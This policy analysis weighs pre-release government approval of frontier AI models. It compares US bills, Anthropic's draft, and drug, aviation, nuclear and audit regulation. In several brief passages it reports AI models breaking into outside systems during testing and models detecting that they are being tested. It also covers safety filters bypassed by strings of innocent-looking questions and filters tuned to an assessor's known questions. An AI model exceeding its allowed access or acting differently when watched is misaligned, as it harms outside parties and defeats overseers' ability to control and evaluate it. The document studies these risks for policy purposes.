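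Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and the new Congress begins in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might advance her revision of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original bill as pending in committee. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

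### One model under two proposals

Suppose that either the American AI Security Act or Anthropic's draft is in force by 2028 and covers the virology model. The company finishes the model on March 1. In both cases, outsiders discover on April 10 that a string of innocent-looking questions gets past the filter.

| Date in 2028 | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Company gives the NSA access and waits | Company releases the model |
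| March 31 | NSA extends its review by 30 days | Customers are using the model while a private evaluator examines it |
| April 10 | NSA finds the weakness and recommends a repair | Evaluator finds the weakness and considers whether the risk is imminent |
| April 13 | Company is repairing the filter | If the evaluator judged the risk imminent, its report to the Commerce Department is due |
| April 28 | Company releases the model with a repaired filter | Weak filter remains in use unless the company has repaired it or a judge has suspended the model |

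The American AI Security Act prevents customers from ever using the model with the weak filter. Under Anthropic's draft, customers have already been using it for 40 days when the evaluator discovers the weakness, and they may be able to keep using it.

The main reason is the threshold in Anthropic's draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico and Reuters, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The virology filter concerns one of these risks, and an attack could easily exceed 50 casualties, so the dispute would be over whether the risk was imminent.

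The company could tell the judge that nobody is known to have used the weakness, and that a weapon-maker would still need a laboratory, materials and months of work. Suppose the weak filter adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That averages 10 deaths a year. A regulator might well refuse to accept that risk, but a judge could reasonably find that no attack was imminent.

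If the NSA is busy and hasn't finished its review by April 30, the company can release the model with the weak filter, and the two laws differ only in the 60-day delay. The NSA may also lack the right people, because it specializes in electronic intelligence and would need to borrow biologists from elsewhere. If the filter is sound, the review under the American AI Security Act could delay a useful medical tool by up to two months without improving safety.

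If nobody discovered the weakness until September, when thousands of laboratories were using the model, Anthropic's draft would work better than the American AI Security Act. As MeriTalk describes the Act, reviews take place before the first release and after substantial modifications, so a new discovery about an unchanged model would not trigger one. Anthropic's draft covers a model's use as well as its release, so a judge could still suspend the model. A stronger law would combine a review before release with a power to withdraw the model afterwards.

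Anthropic has an interest in requiring a judge's approval, because officials shut down its models in June without it. Its draft would also bar every other part of government from suspending a model. Khan described the policy framework Anthropic published, also in June, as an FAA-style system in which government could block models that failed tests. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents that framework, but as reported it is narrower, because a model can fail a test without posing an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

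### Before training, before internal use or before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models, including one the company had not released, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic's models also breached real systems during evaluations. Approval before release would not have prevented these breaches, because it doesn't govern how a company tests a model on its own computers.

Most of the bills would not restrict how a company uses a model internally before release. The American AI Security Act requires a review before release, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill prohibits only giving people outside the company access to a model. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it may not apply if the same kind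 of breach happens again. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict internal use and development, but only if the Secretary learned of the danger in time.

One remedy is to require approval before a company's own staff and software agents use a model for everyday work. By then, the company has tested the model and can show reviewers what the model can do. The rule would cover a model that writes code across the company's systems for months before any customer sees it. It would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach unless it also covered testing, because the company has to test a model before applying for approval.

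A rule for testing would have to focus on the test setup, because reviewers can't yet know how dangerous the model is. They could check whether the test computers can reach the internet, whether the agents can communicate unobserved, and how quickly staff can stop them. The virology filter would be irrelevant during testing because the company would have it turned off.

*Certified Safe* would impose such conditions before training begins. Permission to train would depend on containment and security, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than the company predicted. The paper's main reason is that the weights can be stolen before release. It suggests that government could start by requiring approval before release, then add approval before training when models become more attractive to thieves. The 2026 breaches are a reason to add it sooner, since a model can now do harm from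 inside the company without being stolen.

Such an early decision forces reviewers to rely on predictions. If the company expects a model to be good at virology and it turns out to be excellent at hacking, the approved containment may be too weak. Regular tests during training would help, as long as somebody has the authority to stop training when the results exceed the predictions. An early requirement also delays research on models the company may never release.

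Early requirements are also harder to enforce. A model's release is public, but outsiders may not notice when a company starts using one internally. *Certified Safe* lists this among the main obstacles to its own design, and recommends better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Large training runs are somewhat easier to detect because they cost so much.

A workable compromise would be to check fewer things at the earlier stages. Before training and testing, reviewers would check only containment and security. Before internal use, they would also check the company's monitoring of its own agents. They would check the virology filter only when the company applied to release the model. OpenAI already reviews its models before internal use and before release, so a law could add outside reviewers at those points.

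## What does approval in other industries show?

In the United States, nobody can sell a new drug, put a new type of airliner into service or start up a nuclear reactor until a federal agency has approved it. Publicly traded companies must also hire an outside auditor to check their accounts. AI proposals borrow from all of these systems. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses aircraft certification as its model for approving a design, drug review for checks at each stage of development, and reactor licensing for preventing accidents. Each system has decades of results, including some well-known failures.

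### Medicines and the two kinds of error

Until 1962, US drug law worked much as the American AI Security Act would. A company sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that its drug was safe, and could start selling the drug unless the agency objected within 60 days, or 180 if the agency extended the review. The 1962 amendments removed the deadline and required companies to prove that a drug works and get the FDA's approval before selling it. Since then, a company has had to test a new substance in the laboratory, submit a plan for human trials, which the FDA can halt, run controlled trials and then apply for approval. The paperwork grew accordingly. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that the drugmaker Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968.

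Congress acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the US market because she thought the testing was inadequate. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the harm emerged, and might eventually have approved it. Cato also quotes two drug researchers who believed even the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide out. The best-known success of drug approval therefore depended a good deal on delay and on one stubborn reviewer.

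The old law also left a gap because it controlled sales but hardly regulated experimental use. About 20,000 American patients received thalidomide from doctors who were supposedly testing it, and Seidman counts ten babies born with deformities as a result. Approval before release would leave a similar gap for AI unless it also covered internal tests.

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless drug, or by delaying or rejecting a good one. Journalists can find and name the victims of the first error. People who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify, and FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls them an "invisible graveyard". Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing that had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticized approvals were too frequent to count.

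In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the harm from the second error. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 from 1963 to 1970. To test whether the law was responsible, Peltzman used the growth of the drug market to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and got about 41 a year. The United States also fell behind Britain, introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961 but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

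Having fewer new drugs would benefit patients if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman tested whether exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962. If they had, doctors should have prescribed less of a drug as they gained experience with it. Demand barely fell over four years, and he concluded that the law had prevented little waste. He estimated the net loss to patients at $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions, but warned readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude.

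The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had started before the law and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier decline in his model, and he answered that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective. The senators objected, more persuasively, that sales are a poor measure of medical value because doctors often prescribe badly. Peltzman had anticipated this by checking expert judgments. California's list of drugs for patients on public assistance, for example, included 43 percent of the new drugs from before the law and only 29 percent of those from after it. But his article did not estimate the law's effect on safety, which was half its purpose.

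When senators pressed Peltzman about drugs that Americans lacked, he mentioned practolol, a British heart medicine. A few years later Britain withdrew it from general use because it had damaged patients' eyes. Other delays are harder to defend. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. FDA staff told Seidman that one official had been able to block heart drugs for years.

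In a standard trial for FDA approval, a drug that does nothing has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be for 25 diseases. They looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm, counting both the side effects of a useless drug and the harm of withholding a good one.

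| Disease | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By this reckoning, the usual threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it, and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer, which is milder. The results depend heavily on the assumption that a new drug has a 50 percent chance of working before the trial. If that chance is 60 percent, the 2015 figure for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. Draft FDA guidance treats such starting assumptions as information from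 before the trial, and *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) prefers that description to "subjective beliefs."

Deadlines returned in 1992, when drugmakers agreed to pay fees and the FDA agreed to decide standard applications within 12 months and priority ones within six. Congress shortened the standard limit to 10 months in 1997, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues then found that 14 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline later had safety problems, compared with 3 percent of others. The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter admitted leaving out several safety warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he still found a link after revising his analysis. Part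 of that link may exist because difficult drugs take longer to review. Even so, the finding is a reason for concern about AI bills that would give reviewers 30 or 60 days.

The numbers don't transfer to AI. Peltzman valued drugs by what buyers would pay, but the people endangered by a model that poorly filters virology requests are mostly not its customers. Isakov and colleagues could look up how many Americans die of each disease, but no such figures exist for AI disasters that haven't happened. Another effect of delay, that people turn to substitutes, probably does transfer. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, points out that patients waiting for a drug to be approved turn to unsafe or ineffective substitutes that the FDA doesn't control. AI users waiting for a model to be approved could likewise turn to an open-weight or foreign one.

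### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, and separately approves the factory that builds the aircraft. It has too few engineers to check every part, so the law lets it delegate checks to the manufacturer's employees. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays and manages them.

The FAA had delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing by the time it certified the aircraft in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that the software could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. The software also relied on a single sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual did not describe it. Faulty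 sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and on grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. In a 2016 survey cited in the report, 39 percent of the responding Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure. The FAA had approved the aircraft, but its approval depended on what Boeing chose to tell it.

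The FAA also had the authority to ground the aircraft after the first crash, but this didn't help because officials judged that they had time to wait for a fix. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the employees who carry out delegated checks, and by creating penalties for managers who interfere with them. It kept delegation because the FAA could not have replaced Boeing's engineers. The MAX case does not prove that certification fails in general. From February 2009 until January 2025, no large US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger, although much of that record is due to pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation.

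An AI regulator would probably depend on companies even more than the FAA does. An outside expert can recognize a bad aircraft design because the physics is well understood and engineers have records of a century of accidents to study. The people who know a frontier model best work at the company that trained it. The embedded evaluators Anthropic pays are more independent than the Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA, since they work for other organizations, but they still rely on what the company lets them see.

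### Nuclear power and its private inspectors

A nuclear operator needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission both to build a reactor and to run it. The commission continues to supervise plants after approving them, and stations inspectors at every one. It also makes operators report performance figures and security events, and sends more inspectors to plants with repeated or serious problems, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) for the research organization RAND.

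American reactors became several times more expensive to build during the 1970s and 1980s, and critics blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules. In the worst cases, requirements changed during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and builders had to redo finished work. But a 2020 study of US plants by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules were one important cause among several. Much of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision, and construction workers had also become less productive. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that costs had fallen in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors, though critics questioned the Korean cost data. So licensing alone can't explain the whole American increase. For an AI company, a requirement that changes halfway through a review could be more expensive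 than a strict one that stays fixed.

After Three Mile Island, the power companies also set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other companies' plants visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades. In 2010, INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. INPO had an interest in reporting this, and federal rules became stricter over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

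The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, needed the regulator. INPO criticized the plant for years with little result, because the owner could ignore its peers. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

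Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body for AI could work in a similar way, but nuclear companies had two advantages. Most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share their problems with one another without losing customers. They also knew that an accident at any plant could shut down every plant. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A misuse disaster might also hurt the company responsible much more than its rivals.

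### Who inspects the auditors

An auditor of company accounts checks a sample of records against published accounting rules and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. US law has required listed companies to have these audits since the 1930s. This requirement resembles a compulsory AI audit more than approval before release, because it doesn't make companies get a regulator's approval for their products.

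Until 2002, accounting firms mostly policed one another. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts, and the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted a multibillion-dollar fraud six months later. Arthur Andersen had audited both. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so an honest but unwelcome opinion could have cost Andersen that income. Another large firm, Deloitte, had just reviewed Andersen's auditing practice and given it a clean report.

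Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Fees on listed companies and brokers pay for it. The same law banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, unlike the plants in Gujarat's reformed system.

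The best evidence that inspection helps comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their auditors, so researchers could compare auditors who faced inspection with those who didn't. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect reported more weaknesses in companies' controls and more doubts about companies' survival, and that their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if the threat of inspection made auditors more careful.

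Audits are still far from reliable. In 46 percent of the audits that the board reviewed in its 2023 inspections, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The figure fell to 39 percent the next year. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the rate across all audits may be lower, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong. Staff at KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and improved the paperwork in advance, and in 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million. An AI company that learned which virology questions an assessor planned to ask could similarly tune its filter to those questions before the test.

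Financial auditors have a large advantage over AI auditors because they can compare a claimed payment with a bank record, and accounting rules define the correct entry. AI auditors have no equally settled rules for judging a filter.

### What the compliance systems have in common

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American systems that enforce security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. Nuclear power is the only one of the four cases above that they covered, and their study concerns protection against theft and sabotage, not whether a product is safe to release. They found that a system needs four things: an authority with enough power, staff and expertise; clear requirements; a way to verify compliance; and penalties or benefits that make compliance worthwhile. Systems that were weak in one of these had more gaps in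 security.

Verification failed most clearly where companies vouched for themselves. The Defense Department once let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, audits of a sample of contractors found that they had not consistently applied the required controls, including basic ones such as a second login step. The department now makes many contractors hire outside assessors. Officials found similar problems when they started auditing health-care organizations. Outside checks can also fail, as when some scanning tools used to verify payment-card security missed known weaknesses and companies with serious flaws received certificates.

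Staffing was another common problem. The number of investigators enforcing health-privacy rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose. When the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies fell behind, some agencies used unapproved services. Officials can also neglect their own standards. They went more than ten years without updating cybersecurity guidance for the chemical industry.

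Mitch and colleagues could not determine which system produces the best security, because too little data is public. They favor independent verification over self-certification, and they see government-enforced standards as the strongest option for catastrophic risks but also the most burdensome for companies.

### How AI models differ

AI models change much faster than the products these approval systems were built for. A drug's formula or an airliner's basic design can stay the same for decades, whereas developers release new frontier models every few months. Even with an aircraft, one late software change escaped proper review. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that use AI. It can approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the maker can make them without a new application. AI developers could get similar permission for routine updates, but not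 for abilities that nobody predicted. For those, continuous supervision of the company, as in nuclear power, is a better model than a single approval.

Tests of AI safeguards also predict harm less well than drug trials do. A drug trial measures what happens to a sample of patients who take the drug, so its results help predict what will happen to similar patients. But people who want to misuse an AI model look for cases the testers missed. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which no drug or aircraft part can do.

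AI models can be easier or harder to recall than other products, depending on how they are released. The painkiller Vioxx was on the US market for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, and an FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within hours if someone notices the danger, although it can't take back what users have learned. Nobody can recall published weights, so regulators couldn't undo the effects of mistakenly approving an open-weight model.

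## What are the reasons for requiring approval?

Regulators of drugs and aircraft have delayed good products and approved bad ones. Supporters of approval for AI therefore have to show that its benefits would justify the risk of such mistakes, and that lawsuits, insurance and compulsory audits would not provide those benefits equally well. Their main arguments concern who pays for a disaster, whether anyone can undo it, who interprets the evidence, and who has the right to accept the risk.

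### Who pays for a disaster

A developer keeps the profit from releasing a model but would bear only part of the cost if the model caused a disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared AI companies' attempt to build AI smarter than humans to Russian roulette, WPXI reported. Players of Russian roulette risk only their own lives, but a pathogen designed with an AI model could harm people who never used it.

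Suppose, using invented numbers, that the virology model with the weak filter has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a disaster that costs $100 billion. The average cost is $100 million. Repairing the filter costs $30 million and halves the chance of disaster, which saves $50 million on average, so the repair is worth making. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its own average loss is only $20 million, and the repair saves it only $10 million. The company therefore saves money by not repairing the filter, even if it expects to lose every lawsuit.

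The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules work better than the threat of lawsuits when a company might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, but worse when the company knows more about the risk than a regulator does. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, so Shavell's analysis doesn't settle whether rules or lawsuits would work better for it.

Compulsory insurance might solve the problem without requiring a regulator's approval. An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion would charge at least $100 million, and could charge $50 million less if the company repaired its filter. The company would then have a reason to spend $30 million on the repair. For disasters too large to insure, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the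 bankrupt company leaves $80 billion unpaid. If ten smaller accidents happen for every disaster, an extra $8 billion in damages for each smaller accident would make the company bear the full average cost.

Both ideas require someone to estimate the odds of a disaster. Insurers have no record of AI disasters on which to base a price, and a court would have to guess how many small accidents happen for each large one. An insurer would also want to examine the filter before covering it. If the law required insurance before release, the insurer would in effect decide which releases to approve, with no public standard and perhaps no appeal.

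Victims also have to find out whom to sue. Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and the CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan, would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a law would suit a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim knows who did it and the damage was small. Tracing an epidemic to a series of innocent-looking laboratory questions would be much harder.

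Liability is a good alternative to approval when the harm is moderate and traceable. The argument for approval is stronger for start-ups that couldn't pay damages and for disasters on the scale of a pandemic.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Waiting for better evidence before releasing a model is valuable because a release can be permanent. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous, but a company that waits a month can still release its model afterwards. Third Way cites the risk of irreversible harm in its case for compulsory vetting, and wants decisions to block or release a model to be temporary and reversible as far as possible.

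But this argument supports requiring approval for only some releases. If a model gives bad tax advice, the company can correct the model and compensate the customer. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a narrower system in which regulators would eventually decide whether companies could release "potentially high-risk" frontier models. If independent tests didn't show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

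Belfield would use computing power to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. That makes sense for rules that apply before training, but once a company wants to release a model, assessors can test the model itself. They could run a short test with the safeguards off, clear models that are poor at virology and hacking, and fully review only the rest.

The argument for requiring approval is strongest when a company wants to publish the weights of a dangerous model. It is only somewhat weaker when the company keeps the model on its own computers. The company can then repair the model's filter or switch the model off, but it can't undo what a weapon-maker has already learned.

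A company also keeps more options if it releases a model in stages. Third Way would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. A few vetted customers are less likely to misuse the model, and they may find a weak filter before everyone else can use the model.

### The company as its own judge

Suppose the imagined company finally tests its filter with 300 strings of laboratory questions, and the filter blocks 285. One executive could reasonably think this is good enough, because the company also monitors accounts for suspicious behavior, and another that 5 percent is far too many to let through. If each day of delay costs the company $5 million, its executives have a reason to prefer the first view, and they can honestly do so. OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026, when it had to decide whether its doubts about Astra triggered its own rule on halting development.

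Senator Elizabeth Warren argued late in 2026 that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves, WPXI reported. Her example was the chipmaker Nvidia, which is weak evidence about how AI developers interpret safety tests. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said more specifically that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their behavior is harder to explain. If the evidence about their safety also becomes harder to interpret, the choice of who interprets it matters more.

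Purser's institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. If companies had to publish the results, audits might deal with the conflict of interest well enough without approval. An outside auditor would report the 15 failures, and virologists could publicly dispute the company's view that they didn't matter. Few executives would want to release a model after an auditor had publicly called its filter useless.

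Publicity works less well when the result is ambiguous. The company could publish the 15 failures, point to its account monitoring and release the model anyway. The auditor couldn't safely publish the questions that got through, so most outsiders would see only a summary. An outside decision-maker is therefore most useful when the evidence is inconclusive, the possible harm is severe and the details have to stay secret, all of which are true of biological misuse.

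Outsiders also have their own interests, whether they are auditors paid by the developers or officials who answer to a president. An approval rule removes the company's conflict of interest from the final decision but may introduce another.

### Who may accept the risk

Even a company that interpreted its evidence perfectly would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose it correctly calculates that the virology model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Virologists can't say whether that is low enough, because that depends on how people weigh the model's benefits against the danger. The people in danger have a strong claim to take part in that decision, at least through a government they can vote out.

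The companies' own statements support requiring approval. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 1-in-4 chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly", according to WPXI. If he is even roughly right, a few executives are taking an enormous risk on behalf of people who never chose them. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further than requiring approval, proposing a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans.

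However, people impose risks on strangers every day without asking an official first. Legislatures accept the danger of driving, for example, by passing traffic laws rather than approving each trip. Congress could similarly decide how much risk an AI model may pose and leave companies, auditors and courts to apply the limit.

A public body can set a legal limit on risk without approving every model. But nobody can yet measure a model's risk accurately enough to compare it with a legal limit, as a driver can compare a car's speed with the speed limit. Whoever applies a vague standard to a particular model therefore also decides, in effect, how much danger the public must accept. This makes the argument from legitimacy a stronger reason for official approval when the written standard is vague.

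Officials who approve models aren't automatically accountable, either. The US government shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026 without publishing its reasons. Third Way argues that the White House already has a veto over models, so a formal process would make its use of that power more predictable. An American agency would also answer only to Americans, even though a pathogen made with a model's help could kill people anywhere.

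### What the polls found

Americans strongly support outside checks on AI models before release, but they are less sure that government should have the last word.

El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 86 percent of US adults in a Quinnipiac University survey favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The university surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Thirty percent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI and 47 percent wanted to slow it, in both cases to allow time for safety assessments. Another 14 percent wanted to keep the current pace, and 5 percent wanted to speed up. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) adds that 74 percent distrusted the leaders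 of AI companies. However, a company could meet an independent standard without anyone's approval, so the 86 percent may not all support requiring approval before release.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) addressed the question more directly. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. 89 percent supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of a system "if it is found to pose a risk". But when asked who should generally have the final say if government and the companies disagree about safety, only 49 percent chose government, while 16 percent chose the companies and 35 percent weren't sure.

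The difference between 80 and 49 percent probably comes from the wording. In the question about blocking, somebody has already found a risk, whereas the question about disagreements leaves open who is right. An approval authority would mostly face such disagreements, so 49 percent is the better guide to how people would see its hardest decisions. Verasight surveyed people during the shutdown of Anthropic's models. When it asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether the model was safe, 56 percent said they didn't know enough to answer.

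Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) asked 2,000 adults, from September 6 to 11, 2025, whether AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". Such a requirement would put the burden of proof on the companies, as an approval rule would. Seventy-six percent said yes, 12 percent said no and 12 percent were unsure. Demand Progress is an advocacy group, and its question did not mention the cost of proving safety or who would judge the proof.

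The best evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which put eight versions of the question to 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. The voters came from online panels that people choose to join, and the stated margin of error was 4.2 points.

| Question | For more oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
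| Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Support or oppose a formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

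More voters chose oversight than the alternative in every question, but support varied by 19 points. It was highest when the only alternative was no regulation, which few people want, and lowest for national-security testing. In the full results from the AI Policy Institute (2026), a question about such testing began by telling voters that the government was already working with major companies to let its experts test models before release.

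Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI depended even more on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. A campaigner could therefore quote either 63 or 21 percent as public support for a ban. A poll that offers only a strict rule or no rule will exaggerate support for the strict rule.

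Poll results are more reliable when people can choose a middle option. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a May poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation that gave Republican voters three choices. Mandatory testing got 71 percent, voluntary testing 17 percent and release without testing 12 percent.

Most voters still support regulation when competition with China is mentioned. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed from April 3 to 7 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

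People are much more divided about who should make the rules than about whether AI systems should be tested. In 2025, Gallup found that 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, but 54 percent wanted government to write the rules and 53 percent wanted companies to write shared ones. The last two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some people must want both. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that also found broad support for caution and little agreement on who should regulate.

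### Is a month's delay worth it?

Safety checks may slow AI development, and whether a particular delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose again that releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, and that an official review halves this chance. The review then saves $50 million on average. If it delays the release by 30 days, at a cost of $5 million a day, the delay costs $150 million, three times as much as the review saves.

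The table changes these invented numbers.

| What changes | Average saving | Cost of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 million | $150 million | Loses $100 million |
| Review takes 10 days | $50 million | $50 million | Breaks even |
| Review removes the risk completely | $100 million | $150 million | Loses $50 million |
| Chance of disaster is 1 in 100 | $500 million | $150 million | Gains $350 million |
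| Disaster costs $1 trillion | $500 million | $150 million | Gains $350 million |
| Disaster costs $1 trillion, but its chance is 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $150 million | Loses $100 million |

With the original chance of 1 in 1,000, the review is worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than $300 billion. A pandemic could cost far more. Economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, including the value of lives lost. If an AI model could help cause a disaster of that size, the same review would be worthwhile at any chance above about 1 in 53,000.

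Nobody knows whether the real chance is above or below that. No AI model has caused a pandemic, so there is no past frequency to work from. Amodei's 1 in 4 estimate doesn't help, because it concerns AI's whole future rather than a single release. Even 1 in 1,000 may be less cautious than it sounds. If companies released 20 models a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years would be about 18 percent.

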